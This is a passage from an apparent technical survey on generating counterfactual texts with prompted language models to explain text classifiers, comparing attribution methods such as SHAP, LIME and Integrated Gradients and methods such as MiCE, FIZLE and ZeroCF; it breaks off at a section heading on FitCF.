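# Counterfactual Text from Prompted Language Models, Guided by Feature Attribution

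## What a counterfactual text is and how important words are found

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular review was labeled positive. A counterfactual text, which is a lightly edited copy of the input that the classifier labels differently, can partly explain the decision. For example, if a classifier labels "a slow but brilliant film" positive and "a slow but tedious film" negative, comparing the two shows that the second adjective decided the label, at least for this sentence.

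Until about 2023, researchers usually trained a model to write counterfactual texts. Many now prompt a general-purpose language model instead, and some include in the prompt a list of the words that drove the original prediction. The list comes from feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input word by its contribution to a prediction. The language model may or may not use the list, and the rewrite can look the same either way, because the model can arrive at the same edit without it.

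### The nearest text with another label

Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ the original text. The counterfactual $x'$ is the solution of a constrained search:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two texts. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, state the condition in this form. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, instead require a particular new label, $f(z) = y'$. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two labels but not when there are six topics, because the nearest text that is no longer about sport may be some distance from the nearest text about politics.

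No practical method solves this problem exactly. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a five-word sentence has about 150,000 neighbours at one substitution and about nine billion at two, not counting insertions and deletions. Methods therefore return a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction, and "minimal" in this literature nearly always means "small". The formula also allows edits that make poor explanations, such as a misspelling that makes the classifier err. Adversarial attacks look for such edits, which readers overlook. An explanation needs changes that readers notice and understand, so researchers also require the text to be fluent.

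Whether the classifier's output or the text's true label must change depends on the purpose. To explain a classifier, the new text must change its output, whether or not the true label changes. Testing a classifier requires a new true label, and the interesting cases are those where the output stays the same. Texts used as extra training data also need a new true label, or at least someone who can say what the label now is. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label machine-written variants of existing sentences and kept those whose label differed from the original's. A classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 91.6% accuracy on the originals to 72.3% on those variants. If the classifier's prediction stayed the same on such a variant, the variant is useful for testing but may well be useless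 as an explanation.

Every experiment involves an explained model, a generator and a judge. The explained model is the classifier whose prediction is being explained. It is often BERT, a language model from Google that researchers fine-tune for classification. The generator is the language model that writes the counterfactual, and the judge is the model or person that decides whether the label has changed. In the film example, BERT labels "a slow but brilliant film" as "positive". A user prompts the generator to make the review negative with as few changes as possible, and it returns "a slow but tedious film". The user then runs BERT again to check whether the label has changed, so BERT is both the explained model and the judge. If the generator had written "a slow but competent film", BERT might still have returned "positive" while a human reader might have called the review lukewarm. Some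 researchers use a judge other than the explained model, and this choice can change the results considerably.

### Four ways to score a word

A toy classifier makes the attribution methods easy to compare. Let $s$, $b$ and $r$ stand for "slow", "but" and "brilliant", each equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is gone, and let the probability of "positive" be

$$F = 0.5 - 0.3s + 0.4r + 0.2\,s\,b\,r$$

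"Slow" lowers the score by 0.3 and "brilliant" raises it by 0.4. "But" has no effect alone but adds 0.2 when the other two words are present. "A" and "film" have no effect. The whole sentence scores 0.8.

Gradient saliency measures how steeply the class score rises or falls as one input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for pixels: near a given input, a complicated score function $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves roughly like a linear one, and the derivative supplies the linear weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applies the idea to text, where each word enters the network as an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. That yields hundreds of derivatives per word. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two ways of reducing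 them to one score, the length of the derivative vector or its product with the embedding $e_i$:

$$\text{score}(w_i) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left| \, e_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_i} \right|$$

In the toy classifier, with $s$, $b$ and $r$ as one-number embeddings, the derivatives at the full sentence are −0.1 for "slow", 0.2 for "but" and 0.6 for "brilliant", so "but" outranks "slow". This ranking is right for the full sentence, because "but" offsets most of the negative effect of "slow". However, it doesn't show how much "slow" would lower the score in a sentence without "but".

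Gradients can also fail outright. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input accounts for the entire rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from an empty baseline $\bar{x}$ (for text, usually embeddings of all zeros) and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

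$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For "brilliant", the derivative at fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $0.4 + 0.2\alpha^2$, which averages 0.47. "Slow" gets −0.23 and "but" gets 0.07. These add up to 0.3, the difference between the baseline's 0.5 and the sentence's 0.8. This property, called completeness, holds in general. Plain gradients lack it, and here they add up to 0.7.

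Both methods need the classifier's weights. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only its outputs. It deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each damaged copy $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, written $z'$. Copies close to the original count for more, by a weight $\pi_x$ that shrinks with distance:

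$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

A cap $K$ on the number of words keeps the explanation short. The toy sentence has eight deletion patterns that matter. If the weight halves with each deleted word, the fitted coefficients are 0.49 for "brilliant", −0.21 for "slow" and 0.09 for "but". The fitted line only approximates the true output, giving 0.75 for the full sentence instead of 0.80.

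SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, closes that gap. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the words one at a time, note how much the output moves when word $i$ arrives, and average over all orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

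$N$ is the set of all words, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when the classifier has only the words in $S$. The three words that matter can be added in six orders. "Brilliant" adds 0.4 in four of them and 0.6 in the two where "slow" and "but" are already present, so its average is 0.47. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word effects, only this one matches the output exactly, assigns zero to absent features, and never lowers a word's score when the model comes to depend on it more. They also show that LIME's regression yields the same values under one specific weighting, a version called Kernel SHAP. For $M$ words, a copy that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight $(M-1)/\bigl[\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)\bigr]$.

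| Method | "slow" | "but" | "brilliant" | Access needed | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (signed) | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | weights | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.23 | 0.07 | 0.47 | weights | typically 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| LIME | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 | outputs | one call per damaged copy |
| SHAP | −0.23 | 0.07 | 0.47 | outputs | up to $2^M$ calls if exact, fewer with sampling |

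In a timing example for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies. Exact Shapley values for a twenty-word sentence would take about a million model calls, so in practice people estimate them by sampling. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree here only because the toy function is so simple. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, where Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the Shapley calculation splits it equally. They consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

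A prompt usually lists a few important words without their scores, which leaves out a lot of information. All four methods rank "brilliant" first. If words are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, gradient saliency puts "but" second and the other methods put "slow" second. But deleting "slow" moves the toy classifier further towards "positive", to 0.9, so a generator that edits "slow" as well as "brilliant" may make the label harder to flip. The scores also don't show what to replace a word with. Changing "brilliant" to "superb", for example, would not change the label. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with "It is great for kids". "Great" and "kids" rank as important, yet swapping "great" for "scary" or "kids" for "no one" leaves the prediction positive.

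Attribution faithfulness, the match between the scores and what the explained model relies on, is hard to check. The usual tests are comprehensiveness, which deletes the top-scored words, and sufficiency, which keeps only those words. Both measure how the prediction changes. However, the prediction score may drop just because the altered input is unlike the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted tests of this kind for that reason and argued from axioms instead.

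### Measuring a rewrite

The flip rate is the share of rewrites whose label, according to a judge $J$, differs from the original's:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[J(x_i) \neq J(x'_i)\bigr]$$

Papers also call it validity, label flip score or success rate. Some count a flip only when the rewrite reaches a chosen target label.

Minimality has two common measures. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, count it in words and divide by the length of the original:

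$$d_{\text{edit}}(x, x') = \frac{\text{Lev}(x, x')}{|x|}$$

"A slow but tedious film" is one substitution in five words from the original, so 0.2. Some papers report one minus a normalised distance and call it similarity, which is worth checking before comparing two tables. Embedding similarity looks at meaning instead. An encoder turns each text into a vector, $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

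$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{e_x \cdot e_{x'}}{\lVert e_x \rVert \, \lVert e_{x'} \rVert}$$

The encoder should be a different model from the one being explained. Bhan and colleagues note that a sentiment classifier gives any two positive texts similar embeddings, whatever they are about.

Perplexity stands in for fluency. A language model, usually the small and old GPT-2, assigns each token $t_i$ (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it:

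$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

If every token had probability 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, though not necessarily better written.

Flip rate and minimality trade off because a looser limit on distance from the original allows more candidate texts. Every text within distance 0.2 of the original is also within distance 0.4, so the best attainable flip rate can rise but not fall as the limit loosens. A generator that writes once, without querying the classifier, also has no information about where the label changes, so the safest way to flip it is to change the text more than necessary.

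A flip rate is hard to interpret without the edit distance, because a model can often flip more labels by changing more of the text. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to mask a fixed share of a text and another to fill the gaps to fit a new label. On IMDB film reviews, raising the masked share from 30% to 50% lifted the flip rate, as judged by an outside classifier, from 75.8% to 93.2%, but doubled the edit distance from 0.33 to 0.66. The trade-off was sharper for prompted models. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models wrote counterfactuals to their own predictions. On an income dataset, also asking for minimal edits cut the average flip rate from 97.14% to 36.30%, though the rewrites that still flipped the label were closer to the originals than before.

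### What the trained methods did

Methods that use the classifier while generating text can avoid much of this conflict, but they need more computation. In the clearest example, MiCE, Ross and colleagues first fine-tuned T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, on the classifier's training data. They masked the 20 to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients, put the label in front, and trained T5 to restore the missing words. To write a counterfactual, they masked the high-gradient tokens again, put the opposite label in front, and sampled 15 fillings for each mask size. They used a binary search to look for the smallest mask size that still flipped the classifier's prediction, and carried the most promising candidates into another round. On IMDB, every edit flipped the label. An edit changed 17.3% of the words on average and took about 15 seconds.

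In their ablations, masking random tokens instead of high-gradient ones left the flip rate on IMDB at 100% but increased the edits from 17.3% to 25.7% of the words. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, random masking also lowered the flip rate, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Without fine-tuning, IMDB edits grew to 36.0% of the words, while the flip rate fell only to 99.5%. On IMDB, the easy task, the search produced the flips, and attribution and fine-tuning mostly made the edits smaller.

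TIGTEC's results are similar. It masks one important token at a time, taking importance from SHAP or from the classifier's own attention weights, and a BERT-type model proposes substitutes. The search prioritises candidates with low values of $-\bigl(p(y'|x') - \alpha\, d(x, x')\bigr)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the paper's setting, a gain of 0.03 in the target label's probability offsets an extra 0.1 of distance from the original text. In Bhan and colleagues' ablation, random importance scores gave a success rate of 92.0% with 9.4% of tokens changed, while SHAP scores gave 95.6% and 4.4%. The gain in success was significant only at the 10% level, but the evidence for smaller edits was much stronger. A version whose mask-filling model had no task-specific training performed only slightly worse, so moving to prompted models was a smaller change than it may seem.

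To build Polyjuice, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 186,451 sentence pairs so that a user could request a type of change with a control code such as "negation" or "delete", and mark with blanks where it should happen. The classifier plays no part in writing the text, so Polyjuice flips fewer labels than MiCE. In Bhan and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, Polyjuice flipped 60.8% at best, against 99.6% for MiCE.

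Prompting removes the need for sentence pairs, a masker and a fine-tuned filler, so a new task needs only a new prompt. It also removes the guarantee of adherence, which is the extent to which the edits fall on the important words given to the generator. In MiCE, CREST and TIGTEC, the filler can write only where the mask is, so every edit falls on a selected word. A prompted model rewrites the whole sentence and can change any word.

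### An early comparison

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared older methods with prompting, using BERT both as the classifier to be explained and to judge the results. They took 1,000 short film-review sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 texts from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. HotFlip uses gradients to predict which token substitutions will change the output most. CLOSS works similarly, but considers only substitutes that are plausible in context according to a language model, and uses Shapley values to choose among them. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo, either with a plain instruction ("naive") or in two steps, where the model first identifies the important words ("guided").

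| Measure | CLOSS | HotFlip | FIZLE-naive | FIZLE-guided | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, SST-2 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Flip rate, QNLI | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Similarity, SST-2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Similarity, QNLI | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity, SST-2 | 489 | 653 | 277 | 312 | 139 |
| Perplexity, QNLI | 102 | 132 | 69 | 80 | 80 |

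Similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance, so a higher score means the counterfactual is closer to the original text. The substitution methods were better than the language models at flipping labels, although on SST-2 only CLOSS was. The language models wrote more natural text. Their lower perplexity comes partly from rewriting more, since on SST-2 the language-model methods that changed the original most had the lowest perplexity.

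Prompting worked poorly on QNLI. The flip rate was 0.42, and it fell to 0.26 when GPT-4-Turbo named the important words itself. Any fluent reader can spot the few words that express sentiment, but it is harder to tell from outside what BERT relies on when it matches a question to an answer. McAleese and Keane conclude that for some datasets nobody can reliably tell which tokens matter without the classifier's gradients, and they recommend combining gradient-based techniques with a language model's writing.

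The advice is sensible, but their data only partly support it. CLOSS had access to gradients and also tested candidates on the classifier until one worked, while FIZLE wrote its answer without testing it. Either advantage could explain the gap on QNLI. MiCE's results with random masks suggest that repeated tries alone can be quite effective.

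## FIZLE: the language model names the important words itself

The guided prompt that did so badly on QNLI is a shortened form of a procedure from *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to explain a classifier using only its predicted labels. For each task, the classifier was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They asked a general language model why DistilBERT had predicted each label, instead of computing attribution scores.

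### Latent features, then words, then the edit

The procedure has three prompts, all to the same language model:

1. The user supplies the text and DistilBERT's label, and asks for the "latent features" behind the label. These are general properties of a text, such as its tone or its ambiguity.
2. The user asks which words in the text go with those features.
3. The user asks for a lightly edited version with a different label, changing only some of the listed words.

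One example comes from SNLI, Stanford's collection of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In the first sentence a young family is enjoying the waves at the edge of the sea, and in the second a family is at a restaurant. DistilBERT labeled the pair a contradiction. GPT-4 listed the latent features as location discrepancy, activity mismatch and context inconsistency. The words matching these features would be something like "ocean waves" and "restaurant", and changing "restaurant" to "beach" would probably turn the contradiction into an entailment.

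On samples of 250 texts per dataset, GPT-4's rewrites flipped DistilBERT's label for 98.0% of IMDB reviews, 84.8% of AG News items (short news articles on four topics) and 70.4% of SNLI pairs. GPT-3.5's rewrites flipped 86.4%, 36.7% and 34.1%, respectively. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that AG News was hard partly because the last prompt didn't name a new label, so the model had to choose among three other topics with no indication of which was easiest to reach.

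*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) cites an objection to going through latent features: it adds complexity without a significant gain in performance. The objection comes from *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2024), which was about a different subject. That paper compared methods that swap words directly with methods that encode the text as a vector, perturb the vector and decode it back into words. On short film reviews with a DistilBERT classifier, Growing Net, which swaps in words from the lexical database WordNet, flipped 90% of labels. One vector method, cfGAN, flipped 48%, and it turned a sentence about "one of Polanski's best films" into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all". Another, xSPELLS, flipped 91% but changed the texts more than any other method in the study.

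In that study, "latent" refers to a vector that people can't read, whereas in the three-step procedure it refers to a phrase like "location discrepancy". Delaunay and colleagues did not test any procedure that prompts a language model in this way. Their result is a good reason to distrust added complexity in general, but it isn't evidence about this procedure.

In an ablation on IMDB by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the extra steps helped GPT-3.5 a lot but made almost no difference to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5's score fell from 86.4% to 78.5% without the latent features, and to 59.2% without the word list as well. The corresponding figures for text-davinci-003 were 97.2%, 95.8% and 95.4%, a spread of four or five reviews out of 250.

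*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the three-step procedure, which it calls FLARE, with the two-step version on five newer open models. A fine-tuned BERT classified the rewrites of 45 texts per dataset. On AG News the two-step version flipped more labels with every model, 31% against 13% with Qwen2.5-32B but only two points more with Llama3-70B. On film reviews and SNLI neither version was consistently ahead. Edit distances are not reported with these results, so the two-step version may simply have changed more of each article. Still, the results provide no evidence that the latent features generally help.

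### The naive and the guided prompt

The two-step version is the guided form of FIZLE ("Framework for Instructed Zero-shot Counterfactual Generation with LanguagE Models"). The same group, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), described it in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples.

In the naive form, the user sends a single message that gives the task, the dataset, the text, and the label that a trained black-box classifier correctly predicted. In the same message, the user asks for a counterfactual explanation, defines that term in one sentence, and tells the model to make minimal changes so that the label becomes a specified new one. The model must put its rewrite between two tags so that a script can extract it.

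The guided form uses two messages. The first has the same opening, followed by an instruction to explain the prediction by listing only the words that caused it, separated by commas. The second contains an instruction to write the counterfactual by changing only a minimal set of the listed words.

Both forms specify the new label, unlike the three-step procedure. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation for Text* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, says only that the new label can be any label other than the predicted one. Any change of label counts as a flip, even if the new label isn't the one requested.

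*Truth or Twist?* includes a rewrite that Llama3-70B produced with FIZLE. The original, a Reuters report from AG News labeled "sports", describes the pitcher Randy Johnson striking out 14 batters in 8 1/3 innings as the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets to end a losing streak. The target label is "business". The answer to the first message would likely be "struck out, batters, innings, National League". After the second message, the model changed "batters" to "deals", "innings" to "quarters" and "National League" to "National Exchange". It also added that the losing streak was "in the stock market".

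The last edit breaks the restriction to change only the listed words, whatever they were, because Llama3-70B added a phrase that replaces nothing in the original. A mask-filling method such as MiCE could not have done this, but FIZLE imposes the restriction only through a sentence in the prompt. The rewrite is also poor business news because it still mentions Johnson, the Diamondbacks and the Mets.

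### Guided against naive

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested both prompts on IMDB, AG News and SNLI, again with fine-tuned DistilBERT classifiers, and used only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly. The same classifiers then judged the rewrites. The generators were four OpenAI models and three open models from Meta, all from 2023 and 2024. They are far behind current models, so the results are best read as showing how the two prompts performed at the time. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) later retested the naive prompt, but not the other one, with newer generators.

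Each cell in the table gives the guided result first and the naive result second. The edit distance is the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it in characters, so the values aren't comparable with the word counts reported for MiCE.

| Generator | IMDB: flip rate (%) | IMDB: edit distance | AG News: flip rate (%) | AG News: edit distance | SNLI: flip rate (%) | SNLI: edit distance |
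|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5 / 59.2 | 0.13 / 0.24 | 30.6 / 49.0 | 0.08 / 0.33 | 32.5 / 56.4 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 97.2 / 99.6 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 82.4 / 84.4 | 0.23 / 0.28 | 73.6 / 78.0 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 93.6 / 99.6 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 62.5 / 90.1 | 0.19 / 0.55 | 66.6 / 79.4 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.6 / 100.0 | 0.41 / 0.64 | 66.3 / 66.6 | 0.17 / 0.49 | 47.1 / 51.4 | 0.19 / 0.28 |
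| Llama 2 7B | 76.6 / 64.7 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 51.1 / 35.3 | 0.24 / 0.49 | 36.8 / 58.3 | 0.30 / 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.1 / 66.7 | 0.53 / 0.72 | 51.7 / 37.6 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 50.2 / 60.0 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 / 97.3 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 47.5 / 75.4 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 44.9 / 61.6 | 0.22 / 0.47 |

The naive prompt flips more labels in 17 of the 21 comparisons. The guided prompt makes smaller edits in 20, and in the other, GPT-4 on SNLI, the distances are practically equal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found neither prompt clearly better. The guidance mostly kept the rewrite closer to the original, although they had expected it to produce more effective counterfactuals, just as asking a model to reason in steps improves results on other tasks.

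The trade-off between flipping labels and staying close to the original text is sharpest for GPT-4o on AG News. Removing guidance raised the share of labels flipped from 62.5% to 90.1%, but lowered embedding similarity to the original from 0.74 to 0.41. At 0.41, the generator has more or less written a different article. Such a rewrite does little to explain why DistilBERT chose the first label, because so many words changed that any of them could have caused the flip.

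For GPT-3.5 on IMDB, by contrast, guidance improved both measures, raising the flip rate from 59.2% to 78.5% and roughly halving the edit distance. (These flip rates are the same as in the 2023 ablation, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.) Llama 2 7B on IMDB and both Llama 2 models on AG News also flipped more labels with less editing. GPT-4o-mini on AG News got the same flip rate with about a third of the editing. One possible reason is that the weaker models rewrote a great deal without getting closer to the target when given a single open-ended request, and the list gave them something definite to do. The paper mentions that the Llama 2 models sometimes returned unrelated, low-quality text.

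On SNLI, the guided prompt had a lower flip rate than the naive prompt with all seven generators. Even with the full three-step procedure, GPT-3.5's flip rate was 34.1%, against 56.4% with the naive prompt, and the edit distances were nearly the same (0.17 and 0.18). This fits what McAleese and Keane found on QNLI. In both datasets the label depends on how two passages relate, which is hard to describe with a list of single words.

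Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the poor SNLI results to language models' weakness at reasoning. Their own baselines suggest another explanation, because querying the classifier, DistilBERT, seems to have helped at least as much as understanding the sentences. BAE, an adversarial attack that replaces words with BERT's suggestions and tries the results on the classifier, does no reasoning, yet it flipped 74.4% of SNLI labels at an edit distance of 0.05. With the naive prompt, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o flipped more, and both needed about three times as much editing. Some of BAE's flips, however, are probably classifier errors that no reader would accept as a change of meaning.

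The other two baselines are less informative. CheckList, a tool that builds test cases from templates, flipped at most 3% of labels on any dataset. Polyjuice flipped 96.9% on IMDB and 95.8% on SNLI, the highest SNLI rate of any method. But its IMDB rewrites kept hardly anything of the original reviews, with a similarity of 0.25 and an edit distance of 0.88.

### What the word list contributes

Unlike the naive prompt, the guided prompt lists certain words and forbids changes to any others. This restriction alone could explain the smaller edits, because a generator limited to changing six words will make a small edit even if those words are not the important ones.

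A control that kept the second message but filled the list with random words from the text would separate the two effects. If the flip rate and the edit distance stayed the same, the choice of words would not matter. Ross and colleagues ran the equivalent test for MiCE with random masks, but the FIZLE experiments don't include one. They also don't measure how often the generators kept to their own lists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave the faithfulness of the explanations to future work.

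The lists turned out to be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues ran FIZLE with Llama3-8B on AG News for the FitCF paper, they found that at least some of the "important words" were missing from the article in 64.5% of instances. One missing word is enough for an instance to count, so the share of invented words could be lower. Some mismatches may also be harmless, such as "win" where the article has "wins". But the second message is an instruction to change the listed words, including any that aren't there. The model can ignore the missing words or insert something new, and either way the list no longer describes the edit. This could be part of the reason Llama3-8B dropped from 75.4% to 47.5% on AG News under guidance, though nobody seems to have checked.

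Invented words are at least easy to catch with a string search. Words that do occur in the text present a harder problem, because the generator has never seen the classifier. It receives the text $x$, the label $y$ and the name of the task. If $W$ is the list it returns and $f$ is the classifier, then

$$P(W \mid x, y, f) = P(W \mid x, y)$$

If two classifiers give the text the same label, the prompt is the same, and so is the distribution of answers, no matter how differently the classifiers work inside.

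Take "a slow but brilliant film" again, with two new toy classifiers. Let $r$ be 1 if "brilliant" is present and $m$ be 1 if "film" is present, and let a score above 0.5 mean "positive":

$$A = 0.3 + 0.5r \qquad\qquad B = 0.3 + 0.1r + 0.4m$$

Classifier $B$ might have learned from data in which favorable reviews happened to use "film" and hostile ones "movie". Both classifiers give the sentence 0.8. A capable language model, asked which word is behind the label, will name "brilliant" in both cases. That is correct for $A$, whose score drops to 0.3 when the word is changed to "tedious". The same edit lowers $B$'s score only to 0.7, so the label stays positive. Changing "film" to "movie" would have flipped it, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the sentence.

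With $B$ the failed flip is at least a warning. A successful flip can mislead as well. Suppose the classifier is

$$C = 0.25 + 0.15r + 0.2m$$

The classifier gives the sentence a score of 0.6. Replacing "brilliant", the word the generator listed, lowers the score to 0.45 and flips the label, even though "film" counts for more. The flip proves that this edit was enough to cross the boundary, but not that the listed word mattered most.

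The language model often guesses the important words well, judging by the flip rates on IMDB. Classifiers learn from labels that people assigned, so a well-trained one usually relies on much the same words as a human reader, and a language model is good at predicting what a human reader would notice. The guesses are least reliable when a classifier has picked up something odd, which is when people most need an explanation. FIZLE's tests also leave out the texts that the classifier got wrong. For those texts, the prompt would falsely state that the prediction was correct, and the generator would have to find reasons for a label that the text doesn't support.

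A better prompt can't fix this, because the missing information is in the classifier. Wang and colleagues' method, ZeroCF, therefore still uses a word list but takes the words from attribution scores for a fine-tuned BERT.

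## ZeroCF and FitCF: important words taken from a classifier's attribution scores

ZeroCF takes its important words from attribution scores, so two classifiers that give a text the same label can produce different lists. ZeroCF otherwise works like FIZLE, first listing the words and then editing the text.

### From scores to a prompt

Let $f$ be the classifier, $E$ the attribution method and $L$ the generator. Wang and colleagues describe ZeroCF as three computations:

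$$y = f(x) \qquad\quad s = E(x, y, f) \qquad\quad x' = L(i, w, y, x)$$

A BERT model fine-tuned on the dataset labels the text $x$ as $y$. The attribution method gives each token a score $s$ for its contribution to that label. A script puts the top-scoring words $w$ into a prompt with the instruction $i$, the label and the text. The generator then returns the rewrite $x'$. It runs only once per text, and BERT doesn't check the rewrite.

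The script cleans the list before it goes into the prompt. BERT adds a special marker at the start and end of every text, and these sometimes get high scores even though nobody can edit them. The script replaces them with the next words in the ranking. BERT also breaks uncommon words into pieces, so a surname such as "Bovina" may have two or three scores. If one piece ranks near the top, the script joins the pieces and lists the whole word.

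The paper's text doesn't specify how many words go on the list, or whether a word with a large negative score, such as "slow" in "a slow but brilliant film", counts as important.

One short AG News item in the paper reports that the seventh-seeded Elena Bovina won the final of the "Pilot Pen tournament", her first tennis title in two years. BERT presumably labels it "sports", and LIME might then rank "tournament", "title" and "seeded" highest. The script fills in a template with the dataset's name, its four categories and the predicted one, then adds that LIME's top words "might be important words leading to" that category. The generator must change the category with minimal edits while "carefully considering" those words. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B replaced "Pilot Pen tournament" with "International Event" and left the rest alone, including the match score.

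The edit probably changed an important word, but any reader would still classify the story as sports. The prompt may be partly responsible. It doesn't specify a target label, so the generator had to choose among "world", "business" and "sci/tech", and "International Event" looks like a slight shift towards "world". The prompt is also less restrictive than FIZLE's guided prompt, which allows changes only to the listed words, so a ZeroCF rewrite can follow the instructions without changing any word on its list.

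For the earlier toy classifier $B$, which relies mostly on the word "film", any of the four attribution methods would put "film" at the top of ZeroCF's list. But the prompt doesn't include the reason "film" matters or a replacement for it. A generator asked to make the review negative would probably still change "brilliant" to "tedious", which wouldn't flip $B$'s prediction. Changing "film" to "movie" would, but that's an odd edit to make when asked for a negative review.

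### Four methods, four lists

The scores come from a Python library that Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues describe in *ferret* (2022). It runs gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP on the same classifier, so users can see how much the methods disagree. One example is the sarcastic sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", to which a sentiment classifier gave a 92% probability of being positive. The methods scored the words for the "positive" label as follows:

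| Word | SHAP | LIME | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The top word is "great" according to SHAP, "nap" according to LIME and gradient saliency, and "movie" according to Integrated Gradients. If words are ranked by absolute score, LIME's top word is instead the second "great", which it scored as evidence against "positive".

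Attanasio and colleagues also deleted each method's top-ranked words and measured how far the probability of "positive" fell. The average fall was 0.41 for SHAP, 0.34 for gradient saliency, 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.01 for LIME. A ZeroCF prompt based on SHAP would therefore have given the generator words that drove this prediction. With LIME, the generator might have changed "nap" to "evening" and left the review positive. The example shows that the list of important words can depend on the attribution method, though it covers only one sentence, and LIME did far better in Wang and colleagues' tests on their own BERT models.

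### FitCF: ZeroCF writes the worked examples

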